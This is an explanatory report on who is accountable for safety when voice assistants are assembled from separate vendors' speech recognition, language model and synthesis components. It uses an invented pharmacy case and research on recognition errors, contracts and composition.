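# Who is accountable for safety in voice assistants assembled from several vendors' components

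## How a voice assistant is built from several vendors' parts

A voice assistant is a computer system that people talk to and that answers aloud. Banks use them for card requests, and clinics use them for intake and reminders (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, *VAmoS Bench*, 2026). Many assistants are built by several companies. One firm's software turns the caller's speech into text. A second firm's language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, writes a reply. A third firm's software speaks the reply, and a fourth firm joins the pieces and sells the result. When such an assistant gives harmful advice, it may be unclear which firm was supposed to prevent it, which must explain it and which must pay. The answer depends partly on law and contracts, and partly on how the pieces fit together and what passes between them.

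### One turn through a cascade

A cascade is a voice assistant that runs speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis in sequence, passing text between them. Most voice agents are cascades, according to *MTVA-Bench* (2026), from the voice technology company Smallest AI, and *Sequential Pipeline Architecture for Voice Agents*, a guide from LiveKit, whose software joins the stages. Both companies have products to sell, but no source contradicts them.

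A turn is one utterance by the user and the assistant's reply to it. It begins when a phone or browser captures sound and sends it over the network. A small program, the voice activity detector, separates speech from silence and background noise. The system must then determine whether the speaker has finished, which is harder because people pause mid-sentence. *Voice agent architecture* (Hall, 2026) describes three methods: waiting for silence, using a signal from the speech recogniser that the utterance seems complete, and running a separate model on the words so far.

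The recogniser turns the audio into a transcript, often while the person is still speaking. Only the transcript reaches the language model, so any mistake in it does too. For *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) built agents that haggle over freight rates and played each of them the same recordings of one speaker. In one line the speaker corrected "eighteen thousand" to "eighteen thousand five hundred". The recogniser lost the "five hundred" in 20 of 26 calls to the two cascades. Whenever a cascade's reply showed that it had settled on 18,000, the transcript lacked those words, and the language model had repeated what the transcript contained. This shows how a recognition error reaches the reply, but a single scripted line can't show how common such errors are.

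The language model receives the transcript, the conversation so far and the integrator's instructions. It can answer directly or issue a tool call, a structured request to other software such as a stock database or a booking system. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a tool call as involving two passes through the language model. The first pass selects the tool, the tool runs, and the second pass writes the reply using the result.

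The synthesiser turns the reply into audio, usually starting on the first sentence while the model is still writing the rest, and the user's device plays it. If the user speaks during playback, the assistant normally stops, but its record of the conversation may not show the interruption. In one freight call, the agent had begun an offer when the caller said "ok", perhaps only to show they were listening. The log contained the agent's whole message, including a closing question the caller never heard, followed directly by the "ok", and the agent registered a deal.

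Each supplier therefore works with only a small part of the call. The table shows the usual arrangement, though an integrator can choose to send a supplier more.

| Stage | Typical delay | What the supplier receives | What the supplier does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the turn | About 0.6 s in one framework, 2.5 s at most (Popoca Moran and colleagues) | The caller's audio | The customer's records |
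| Recognition | About 0.2 s (Popoca Moran and colleagues) | The caller's audio | The integrator's instructions, the customer's records, the reply |
| Language model | 0.3 to 0.8 s to the first words (LiveKit) | Transcript, history, instructions, tool results | The audio, with its tone, hesitation and noise |
| Tool call | About 1 s extra (Popoca Moran and colleagues) | The details in the request | Most of the conversation |
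| Synthesis | 0.1 to 0.2 s to the first sound (LiveKit) | The text of the reply | The caller's audio and the transcript |

Only the integrator's software handles all of these, and nothing in the design obliges the integrator to keep them.

The division already affects how researchers grade language models. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) judges a language model's faithfulness to the conversation against the transcript it received rather than what the caller said, because the model in a cascade "never sees or produces raw audio". A reasonable answer to a wrong transcript therefore passes the faithfulness measure, although the benchmark separately measures whether the whole system completed the task.

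The delays in the table overlap because each stage can start on partial output from the one before. LiveKit puts the total for a well-built cascade at 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports a measured 0.755 seconds to the first audio. Callers in the freight study waited much longer, a median of 2.6 seconds with one cascade and 3.1 with the other, partly because about two thirds of the replies involved a tool. The joining software reported delays 9 and 22 percent shorter than the listener's wait.

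Safety checks take time, so an integrator that wants a fluent product has an ongoing reason to leave them out. Popoca Moran and colleagues recommend that a cascade repeat each amount and ask for confirmation before acting on it, which adds a turn to the conversation. LiveKit warns that a gap of more than two seconds feels broken to the user.

### Cascades and speech-to-speech models

A speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with a single model that takes in audio and produces audio without requiring a text step. It can use tone and emphasis that a transcript discards, and it often recognises speech better. In the freight study, OpenAI's GPT-Live misheard 2.9 percent of spoken sums of money, against about 13 percent for the cascades, although its median wait could not be distinguished from that of the faster cascade. Bogavelli and colleagues found that a French accent cut cascades' task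 completion rate by an average of 10 percentage points, while no speech-to-speech model became significantly less accurate. But outsiders can see less of what happens inside a speech-to-speech model. In a cascade, an investigator can compare the audio with the transcript and the transcript with the reply. In the survey *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that closer integration makes it harder to locate responsibility for intermediate decisions.

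Firms that still use cascades do so mainly for control. According to LiveKit, a cascade lets a firm replace any supplier without changing the others, trace a fault to a particular stage, rely on more mature tool calling, and keep text at every step for auditors in finance, health care and law. *From Text to Voice* (2026) also treats the cascade as the safer choice for teams that need to change vendors.

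Performance is a weaker reason to choose a cascade over a speech-to-speech model. Meyer and colleagues ran 3,300 simulated calls to a fictional bank. Three cascades with the same language model and synthesiser and closely related recognisers handled 69 to 71 percent of their calls correctly, compared with 51 to 67 percent for four speech-to-speech models. A cascade made entirely of NVIDIA models handled 43 percent correctly, partly because its synthesiser failed to start in 33 of 300 calls, so the caller heard nothing. Meyer and colleagues do not regard the ranking as settled. In their results, the choice of parts made more difference than the choice between the two designs.

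### The parties and their roles

A component vendor supplies one stage of the cascade, usually over a network interface or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The integrator joins the components into an assistant and offers it under its own name. The deployer makes the assistant available to callers. A cloud host rents out the computers that run some or all of the system. The user talks to the assistant, often without having chosen it or having a contract with anyone except the deployer. The EU AI Act divides these parties into its own legal roles.

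One firm can fill several roles. ElevenLabs sells speech synthesis as a component and also sells a hosted platform for complete voice agents, which includes its own speech components. LiveKit publishes free software for joining the stages and runs a cloud service for it. It also offers access to models from Deepgram, OpenAI and Cartesia through one interface, without separate account keys. A customer using that interface could build an assistant without dealing directly with the company whose recogniser the assistant uses.

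Some companies build most of a voice assistant themselves. Hippocratic AI, which makes agents that phone patients, has built its own language models and speech recognition. Its researchers Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* that many apparent reasoning errors are really input errors, such as a misheard medication, and that a firm has to control the speech stages to fix them. CVS Health, a large US health care company, is instead bringing Salesforce's Agentforce Health into its call centres, according to a press release, 3BL Media's *CVS Health To Deliver Faster, More Personalized Call Center*. In that arrangement, the deployer and its supplier are separate companies, and the supplier may have suppliers of its own.

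How many real alternatives an integrator has is a further matter. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, starting from 36 model developers, and used a language model to extract the ties between organisations. The part of their map that concerns AI models contains 1,204 companies. The best-connected tenth hold 84.6 percent of the ties. The researchers also computed the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' shares:

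HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The result was 0.036, the value that about 28 companies of equal size would produce.

These figures count publicly reported relationships, not sales. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue data would show even more concentration. The map is also most detailed around the large model developers where the search began, so it is a better guide to the supply of language models than to the supply of speech recognition. This concentration matters for accountability because a small integrator probably has little power to bargain over a leading vendor's terms, and because a fault in one popular component can appear in many assistants with different names.

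### Responsible, accountable and liable

"Responsible", "accountable" and "liable" mean different things, although people use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The party responsible for a task has the job of doing it. The party accountable for an outcome must explain it to someone entitled to ask, such as a customer or a regulator, and put it right. The party liable for a loss must pay for it by law.

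In a cascade, these burdens can fall on different firms. The recogniser's vendor is responsible for transcription. The deployer may have to account for a bad call that none of its staff took part in. Some liability rules do not require fault, so a court may order a firm to pay even if it made no mistake, and a contract may then move the cost to another firm.

Firms find it fairly easy to divide tasks because the stages have clear boundaries, but responsibility for outcomes is harder to divide. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed engineers who work with modular AI systems. According to Cen and colleagues' summary of that work, people took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled and could overlook harm elsewhere in the chain. Every task in a cascade can therefore have an owner while nobody is responsible for what the caller finally hears.

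### The pharmacy case

Suppose a pharmacy answers its phone with a voice assistant. Integrator D sells the assistant under its own name and built it from recogniser A, language model B and synthesiser C, each supplied by a separate vendor. The letters A, B and C also refer to those vendors. The pharmacy is the deployer. The case is invented, but Alfred (2026), in *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency*, reported related problems after one chain adopted AI: delays, incorrect information and privacy concerns.

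A caller with back pain asks the assistant what to take and adds, "I can't take ibuprofen." Component A transcribes this as "I can take ibuprofen." Component B receives that text and recommends ibuprofen, and component C speaks the advice. The caller assumes the assistant accounted for the remark, takes the tablets and is injured.

Each part met its own specification. A's vendor promises a low average word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken:

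WER = (S + D + I) / N

The change from "can't" to "can" is one substitution, which in a 200-word call gives an error rate of 0.5 percent, far below the 5 to 6 percent that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured for their cascades. B's recommendation was reasonable given the text B received. C's audio matched B's text word for word, and D's software delivered every message to the next stage unaltered and on time. The caller had dealt only with the pharmacy and had never heard of A, B, C or D.

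## Which safety properties survive when parts are joined

In the pharmacy case, every vendor can show that its part worked, and the caller is still injured. A safety property is a statement that a component or system will always or never do something under stated conditions. The conditions matter most when parts come from different companies, because one company's output becomes another's input. Engineers have a method for checking whether the conditions match.

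### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning describes each component by an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it then does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a language model that handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the model issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Engineers call this pair a contract, but it is a technical specification and is not legally binding.

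Let Asm stand for the assumption and Gar for the guarantee. A component M meets its contract if everything it can do falls inside this set:

M ⊆ Gar ∪ not-Asm

A component meets its contract if either its guarantee holds or its assumption has failed. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) states the rule the same way. A component whose input violates its assumption therefore meets its contract whatever it does next.

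*Pacti* (2023) uses the word "environment" for whatever must satisfy a component's assumption. In a cascade, the environment of each stage is mainly the stage before it. A chain of three stages therefore keeps its final guarantee if the caller's speech satisfies Asm₁ and two links hold:

Gar₁ ⇒ Asm₂ and Gar₂ ⇒ Asm₃

An integrator can check these links by reading specifications, without seeing inside any vendor's model.

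In the pharmacy case, the link from the language model to the synthesiser holds because component C accepts any text and speaks it faithfully. The link from the recogniser to the language model fails because A's vendor guarantees only a low error rate averaged over many calls, which doesn't ensure that any particular transcript is right. B's vendor assumes that the transcript contains what the caller said, and guarantees only that the advice suits a person who said those words. When the recogniser transcribed "can't" as "can", B recommended the wrong medicine but still met its contract, because its assumption had failed.

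Even when the average word error rate is low, many turns can contain an error. If 5 percent of words are wrong and the errors fall independently, about 40 percent of ten-word turns contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real errors cluster, which lowers that share. An average also gives every word the same weight, so it can hide a higher error rate on important words. Deepgram's *Nova-3 Medical Model* (2025) reports a median word error rate of 3.44 percent but an error rate of 6.79 percent on key terms.

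A's vendor could repair the link by adding a guarantee about negations and drug names. B's vendor could instead drop the assumption that transcripts are correct and train the model to ask again whenever its advice depends on a single word. Integrator D could also, without any vendor's agreement, have the assistant read the remark back, as Popoca Moran and colleagues recommend for amounts. The caller's answer passes through the same recogniser, but the error would now have to go unnoticed in two turns instead of one.

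Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a looser kind of contract, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only in proportion. Such a contract requires a way to measure how far an input departs from the assumption, and they acknowledge that nobody has one for the meanings language models handle. The pharmacy transcript shows the difficulty, since it differs from the caller's sentence by only one word but means the opposite.

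### What the failure rates add up to

Vendors of AI components can seldom promise that a part never fails, so an integrator has to work with rates. Suppose recognition, the language model and synthesis each fail in 1 percent of turns. The share of turns with at least one failure can't exceed the sum:

0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03

If three stages each fail on 1 percent of turns and their failures are independent, at least one stage fails on 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent, of turns. If the failures always occur on the same turns, the share is 1 percent. Bensalem and colleagues derive a probability of at least 0.97 that all three stages are safe, so the share is at most 3 percent even if the failures are not independent. A failure rate of 3 percent per turn is still high for a telephone service. Over a call of ten independent turns, a rate of 2.97 percent per turn gives a 26 percent chance of at least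 one failure.

The 3 percent ceiling covers only failures to meet a specification, and the ibuprofen call doesn't count as one for A, B or C. If m is the share of turns in which every stage meets its specification but the result is still wrong, the ceiling on wrong results is 3 percent plus m. With m at 2 percent, the ceiling is 5 percent, even though every vendor's figure is accurate. No vendor has a reason to measure m, because no vendor's component has failed its specification in those turns.

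*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters such as the Challenger explosion and the Therac-25 radiation machine. It warns that organisations often multiply the low failure probabilities claimed by component makers, then ignore the risk because the result is tiny, which gives them a false sense of control. Accidents can happen even when no component has failed, so safety science treats safety as emergent, meaning that it is simple to describe for the whole system but awkward to describe part by part. The paper's evidence comes from case histories, which show that such accidents happen but not how often a voice assistant would have one.

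A sounder calculation follows the order of the stages:

P(safe turn) = P(transcript right) × P(reply safe, given a right transcript) × P(audio right, given both)

This is the chain rule of probability, which Bensalem and colleagues recommend because each factor matches one stage. Vendors' published figures can't be used as the factors, because a word error rate is not the probability that a transcript is right, and a refusal rate that B's vendor measured on typed prompts applies only to turns in which recognition preserved the request. D can obtain the factors by testing the assembled assistant, as long as "right" is defined by the assistant's purpose. For a pharmacy, a transcript can still be right if it drops "um", but not if it drops "not".

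The estimates also go out of date, because when a vendor updates or replaces its model, Bensalem and colleagues say, the contracts carry over but the probabilities must be measured again. Measuring them is difficult because a language model can answer the same request differently on two occasions. Each step also depends on the conversation so far, while standard statistical guarantees require independent trials. Theirs is a position paper with illustrative numbers, and the estimation methods it calls for are not yet finished.

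### Properties that hold locally, conditionally or only for the whole

Some safety properties don't need this calculation. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, separates "strong" contracts, which must hold wherever someone installs a part, from "weak" ones, which hold only when the surroundings meet extra assumptions. It also describes safety as a property of the system. Applying these ideas to a cascade gives three groups of safety properties.

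| Group | Property | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Local | A's vendor deletes its copy of the audio after a fixed period | Only the vendor's own conduct matters |
| Local | B's vendor does not train models on customers' text | Only the vendor's own conduct matters |
| Conditional | A transcribes within its stated error rate | The audio must resemble what the vendor tested |
| Conditional | B refuses harmful requests | The transcript must preserve the request's meaning, and B must receive enough of the conversation to recognise the harm |
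| Conditional | C marks its audio as AI-generated | Later processing must leave the mark readable, and somebody must look for it |
| Whole system | Callers know they are speaking to a machine | Some part must produce the notice, and the caller must hear and understand it |
| Whole system | A caller in danger gets help | The assistant must catch the signs and judge them correctly, then reach a person who can act |
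| Whole system | Advice fits what the caller said | Recognition, the model and the integrator's instructions all affect it |

Local properties survive when parts are joined, but they cover less than they seem to. The vendor of A, the recogniser, may delete its audio on time while D and the pharmacy keep their own recordings. The caller probably cares whether anyone has a recording of the call, and deletion by one vendor doesn't ensure that nobody does.

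Conditional properties cause the most confusion, because a vendor can describe them as features of its product. Their conditions can also fail when people use the assistant in a way that is ordinary for them. *Amazon Transcribe*, an AWS document about its speech recogniser, lists synthetic speech as an unsupported use for which AWS has not evaluated accuracy. Someone who can't speak and phones the pharmacy with a speech-generating device is therefore outside the recogniser's conditions, and B's refusals would depend on a transcript of untested accuracy.

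No component vendor is naturally responsible for the safety properties of the whole system. When the caller in danger speaks, the recogniser passes on the words but not the fear in the voice. The language model may infer an emergency from those words, but it can't summon anyone unless D has connected a tool for that purpose, and the tool is useless at night if the pharmacy has no one to answer it. A vendor could therefore keep improving its own component without making the emergency response work.

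The assistant's design can change how fragile a property is. If B has to write the notice that the caller is speaking to a machine, the notice depends on B following its instructions, on C speaking it and on the caller not interrupting. If D plays a fixed recording before the cascade starts, most of those dependencies disappear. Kroll and colleagues generally prefer designing out a hazard to relying on a control to catch it. Somebody still has to choose the recording's language and leave it switched on, so D and the pharmacy still have to secure the property.

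### What research on composition has found

The best-developed mathematical results concern fairness. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied systems built from classifiers, programs that sort people into outcomes such as "show this advertisement" or "don't". They used individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. If D(u, v) is the distance between persons u and v for that task, and p is each person's chance of the positive outcome, then

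|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Suppose an employer and a grocery company compete for one advertising slot, and the grocery company wins whenever both bid. Two people are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each with probability 0.5. They differ in how much they want groceries, so the grocery company bids for the first with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2. Each advertiser is fair at its own task, but the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

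Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial distances, and any rule for deciding who wins the slot, some pair of individually fair classifiers produces an unfair system. They also show that parts that look unfair alone can form a fair system. Testing components separately therefore can't establish whether the whole is fair.

They propose a remedy that changes how the classifiers are combined but not the classifiers themselves. The system first picks a task at random, using the same odds for everyone, and then runs only that task's classifier. If the tasks are equally likely, each person in the example has a 25 percent chance of seeing the job advertisement. In a voice assistant, the integrator controls how the parts are combined.

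The theorem doesn't apply directly to a cascade, because a cascade passes data along a line, whereas the advertisers compete. Dwork and Ilvento also examined decisions that combine the outputs of fair components, such as whether at least one college admits a student, and found no general guarantee that the combined decision is fair. A cascade can have a similar problem. If the recogniser makes more mistakes with one accent, a language model that treats every transcript alike will give callers with that accent worse answers.

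*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to whole networks of suppliers. It represents a supply chain as a directed graph, in which each node is a model or dataset and each arrow shows that one depends on another. The graph makes several problems precise. A company that knows its suppliers only within a certain number of steps can miss interactions further up. Control is dispersed when a supplier's change has effects that no adjustment downstream can reverse. Loops can form when a model's output becomes training data for its successor. Components also blend "much like a blended soup", so nobody can separate their contributions afterwards.

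One of their two case studies concerns explanations. Each company explains its own model with a linear approximation, and the company at the end combines the explanations it receives. For a straight chain of d models, the expected squared error of the combined explanation has this upper bound, simplified here:

final error ≤ C^(d−1) × initial error + the errors added along the way

When the constant C exceeds 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Hopkins and colleagues then simulated branching chains of small neural networks on artificial data. The longer or wider the chain, the more the combined explanation differed from one computed with access to every model. A person who followed the combined explanation to get a different decision would consistently have had to change more than necessary.

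In the other case study, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, treating the background of the picture as the sensitive attribute. They trained base models under fairness constraints and then fine-tuned them (trained them further for a new use). The fine-tuned models did not necessarily inherit the base model's fairness. But the stronger the base model's constraint was, the more accuracy the later developer had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The researchers suspect that other upstream choices have similar lasting effects, but they tested only fairness.

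These results apply unevenly to a voice cascade. The soup comparison suits an integrator that fine-tunes B's model on its own conversations, but it suits the joins between stages less well. The text passed between stages stays readable, so finding the missing "can't" doesn't require a mathematical explanation from a vendor. Dispersed control applies in full, because if A's vendor replaces its recogniser overnight, D's test results no longer describe the current product, and D may have no way to restore the old behaviour.

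Models that are each safe alone can be combined to do harm. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this for agents that can reach a forbidden capability only by pooling their capabilities.

Testing the parts may not be enough, and Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, that testing the whole isn't enough either. They use "cascade" in a broader sense, for any interaction of components and companies along a supply chain. Most of the language model audits they reviewed examined either the model in isolation or the finished application from outside. Auditing the model alone misses what other parts do to its input and output, while auditing the application may reveal a bad result but not which interaction caused it.

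The main illustration is an invented mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model responds to the supposed crisis. A moment of stress leads to a formal report, even though each step is defensible given the one before it.

Neumann and Singh call for audits that trace data across the joins and record who controls each join. They present no completed audit, and they acknowledge that publishing the details of safety components could help attackers. Their distinction is still useful for the pharmacy. B would pass an audit on its own, and the telephone service might also pass unless a tester happened to mention a medicine that they could not take. Auditors checking the joins would play that sentence through a phone line,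 compare the audio with the transcript, and find the fault between A and B.

### How car suppliers certify a part for an unknown vehicle

Car manufacturers face the same problem with chips and software they buy from suppliers, and they have a procedure for it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part intended for vehicles the supplier has not seen. The standard's guidelines volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), includes a software component as an example.

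The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, describes how the supplier and the integrator divide the work. The supplier assumes plausible safety requirements and develops the part to meet them. In a safety manual, it lists these requirements and its "assumptions of use", the conditions that the integrator must satisfy. It also prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the part meets the requirements. The integrator then compares the assumed requirements with those of the real vehicle and makes sure that every assumption of use holds. If they don't match, the integrator must reject the part or add its own safety measures. The integrator must also show that the part and the rest of the software are safe together.

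Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a page from the chip maker's safety manual, requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil all the assumptions of use. Microchip also requires integrators to comply with the diagnostic mechanisms they select. These written requirements apply assume-guarantee reasoning and name who is responsible for meeting the assumptions.

ISO 26262 specifies what information a reusable part needs but gives little guidance on how to reuse it systematically, according to Šljivo and colleagues. They write that a check can fail because the contracts contradict each other or because an assumption is unmet or missing. A missing assumption is the hardest to catch because the documents show no error. Evidence from one setting can also mislead in another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's record in the KC-46 military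 tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The system differed in important ways in the new aircraft, pilots were not told, and fatal accidents followed.

AI vendors publish some of the same information, though products differ widely. An AWS document comes fairly close to a list of assumptions of use. It describes intended and unsupported uses and warns customers not to base consequential decisions on transcripts alone. For an example call centre, it ranks errors by harm and rates the substitution of critical terms as medium to high impact. But AWS leaves much of the guarantee to the buyer, who should define and measure effectiveness for each use. In the car industry, the supplier would also provide a safety case for the requirements it had assumed.

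Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) gives much less detail on conditions. It reports average word error rates and lists clinical note-taking and voice agents among the uses, but it has no section on limitations or unsuitable uses. The card for the previous version, *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card*, had a heading for out-of-scope uses. Microsoft does publish guidance elsewhere, such as *Use cases for Speech to text*, part of a series meant to help customers think about the whole system, including the people it affects. But the "Safety evaluations" entry on Microsoft's catalogue page *Azure Speech Speech to text* reads "This information is not available."

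Some of the difference comes from the technology. ZVEI does not treat failure in conventional software as a matter of probability, since a fault either violates a safety requirement or doesn't. A recogniser fails on some recordings and not on others, so its vendor would have to guarantee a rate for a stated kind of error on a stated kind of audio. That is demanding but feasible. A safety manual for component A could report how often the recogniser misses a negation in phone-quality speech, and require the integrator to have the assistant read back any remark about allergies or medicines. D would then know whether B's assumption was safe. Without that figure, D has to measure the rate itself before the pharmacy's first call.

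## What speech recognition loses or adds before the language model reads

D needs to know how often component A, the speech recogniser, gets a safety-critical word wrong. Vendors usually publish an average word error rate instead, which misses much of what can go wrong before the language model reads the transcript. The recogniser may transcribe words incorrectly or add words that nobody spoke. It may also transcribe every word correctly but omit a sound that should change the answer, such as a child's voice.

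### Words misheard

Word error rate counts a lost "not" the same as a lost "um", so a published rate can't show whether the errors fall on drug names, doses and negations or on harmless words. The rate also depends on how the tester tidies the text before counting errors. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial recognisers on the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. OpenAI's Whisper had a lower error rate than Amazon's recogniser with hesitations and repetitions left in the text, and a higher one with them removed. D therefore can't rank two vendors by their published rates unless both prepared the text the same way.

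Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, measured how recognition errors affect the rest of a cascade. They mixed background noise into 272 simulated medical consultations, transcribed each version with Whisper, and used a language model with fixed settings to turn each transcript into a clinical note. Only the noise changed, so any new fault in a note came from recognition. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate from 16.5 to 17.3 percent but doubled the share of unsafe notes from 13.6 to 27.2 percent.

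Small changes in the transcripts had large effects. "Flights of stairs" became "steps", which turned mild breathlessness into near disability. Two hours of intense pain became two days. When one patient denied seeing a circular rash, the transcript dropped the "don't". At least one clinical finding had its negation wrong in 19 percent of consultations without added noise, and in 51 percent with other people talking loudly in the background. These rates can't predict the pharmacy's, because a language model graded the results and they come from written notes rather than spoken advice. They do show that safety can change a lot while the word error rate barely changes.

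In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians whether transcription errors in 298 patient utterances would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Some utterances came from mock consultations and others from real calls in which a voice agent followed up cataract patients. Most errors made no difference, and word error rate was poor at separating those from the serious ones. Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better but were still unreliable.

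The two clinicians initially agreed on only 79 percent of the utterances, so severity is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers tuned a language model to grade errors as the clinicians had, and it matched the clinicians' agreed verdict in 90 percent of 50 test cases. The test was small, and several of the researchers work for Ufonia, which runs the cataract calls. Still, A's vendor or D could use such a method to report harmful errors separately.

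### Words invented

Recognisers can also write sentences that nobody spoke. The best-known evidence, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023, and about 1.4 percent of the transcriptions contained invented text. The researchers judged 38 percent of these inventions harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. In one case, a speaker described a viral illness and Whisper added that they had taken "hyperactivated antibiotics".

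Koenecke and colleagues found invented text by looking for extra words that differed between two runs, so they would have missed any inventions that were the same in both. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had triggered inventions still did. None of the 187 triggered any in five rival services, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But this was a weak test of where other recognisers might fail, because they had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed. The same researchers, publishing as Mei and colleagues, later examined transcripts from October 2023 and again found inventions only in Whisper's.

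Newer studies have found the problem in other companies' recognisers. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked invented text from seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia. All seven invented text, in 21 to 44 percent of the clips. Users would normally encounter far lower rates, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Invented text also appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct, with a word error rate as low as 6.25 percent.

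Many of the inventions were short, ordinary replies. All seven recognisers invented "okay" and "yeah", and six invented "yes". This makes the read-back that could have saved the pharmacy's caller less reliable. If the assistant asks "You can take ibuprofen, is that right?" and the recogniser turns a cough into "yes", the assistant has a confirmation the caller never gave. Asking the caller to name the medicine they can't take would be safer than accepting a one-word confirmation.

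Speech recognisers invent words most often when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that the part of Whisper that writes text is itself a language model, which falls back on likely phrases when the audio provides little information. Whisper large-v3, still in wide use, wrote words for 62 percent of 42 silent clips and 97 percent of 600 music clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports lower but substantial rates on noise for newer recognisers, with 25.2 percent for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3 percent for FunASR.

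Word error rate can't measure text that a speech recognizer produces from audio with no speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead counts any text produced from such audio as an error.

In a cascade, the voice activity detector should remove most silence before the recogniser receives it, but hold music, a television or a long pause in mid-sentence may still get through. Training a recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking helps, but it can also make the recogniser miss real speech. One version of Whisper trained on non-speech audio wrote words for only 17 percent of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered just 41 percent of phrases that someone actually spoke, against 70 percent for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and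 real examples of the phrases it tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recovered 83 percent of the spoken phrases. D should ask A's vendor for both figures, because a recogniser that never writes anything would score perfectly on silence.

### Whose words recognisers get wrong

Error rates also vary between callers, which an average doesn't show. Mei and colleagues found that all six services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for a comparison group. The average rate across the services was 7 percent for the comparison group, 13 percent for people with fluent aphasia and 21 percent for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. After adjusting for other factors, they also found more errors for elderly speakers than for young ones, and a rate 4.9 percentage points higher for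 African American speakers than for white speakers.

Those transcripts date from October 2023, but the gap has probably not closed. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four recognisers on aphasic speech, in which the best had a median error rate of about 21 percent. Of the 56 inventions that Mei and colleagues confirmed, 53 came from recordings of people with aphasia, whose speech often contains long pauses.

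Recognition errors can also increase with the severity of a speech disorder. Dysarthria is a weakness or poor control of the speech muscles that often causes slurring. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), the error rate of Deepgram's Nova-3 rose from 2.8 percent for mild dysarthria to 21.8 percent for moderate dysarthria. Deepgram's medical version did slightly worse, at 3.1 and 23.8 percent. If each word had an independent 21.8 percent chance of error, ten safety-critical words would contain at least one error about 91 percent of the time.

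Accents also matter, as the drop in task completion for French-accented callers showed. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the safety test *VoxSafeBench*, they discarded any synthetic recording on which Whisper's error rate exceeded 5 percent. This removed 9.2 percent of clips in African-accented English and 6.8 percent of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4 to 5.3 percent for varieties of Chinese. The voices were artificial and the comparison crosses languages, so this is weak evidence about real callers.

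A pharmacy serves more elderly and ill people than most businesses, so D could test A on a typical sample of the public and still underestimate the errors the pharmacy's callers will encounter.

### Risks that only the sound reveals

A transcript can get every word right and still leave out important information in the speaker's voice. Suppose someone with suddenly slurred speech phones a pharmacy's voice assistant and asks which painkiller to buy. The slurring may be a sign of a stroke, but the language model receives only an ordinary question about painkillers.

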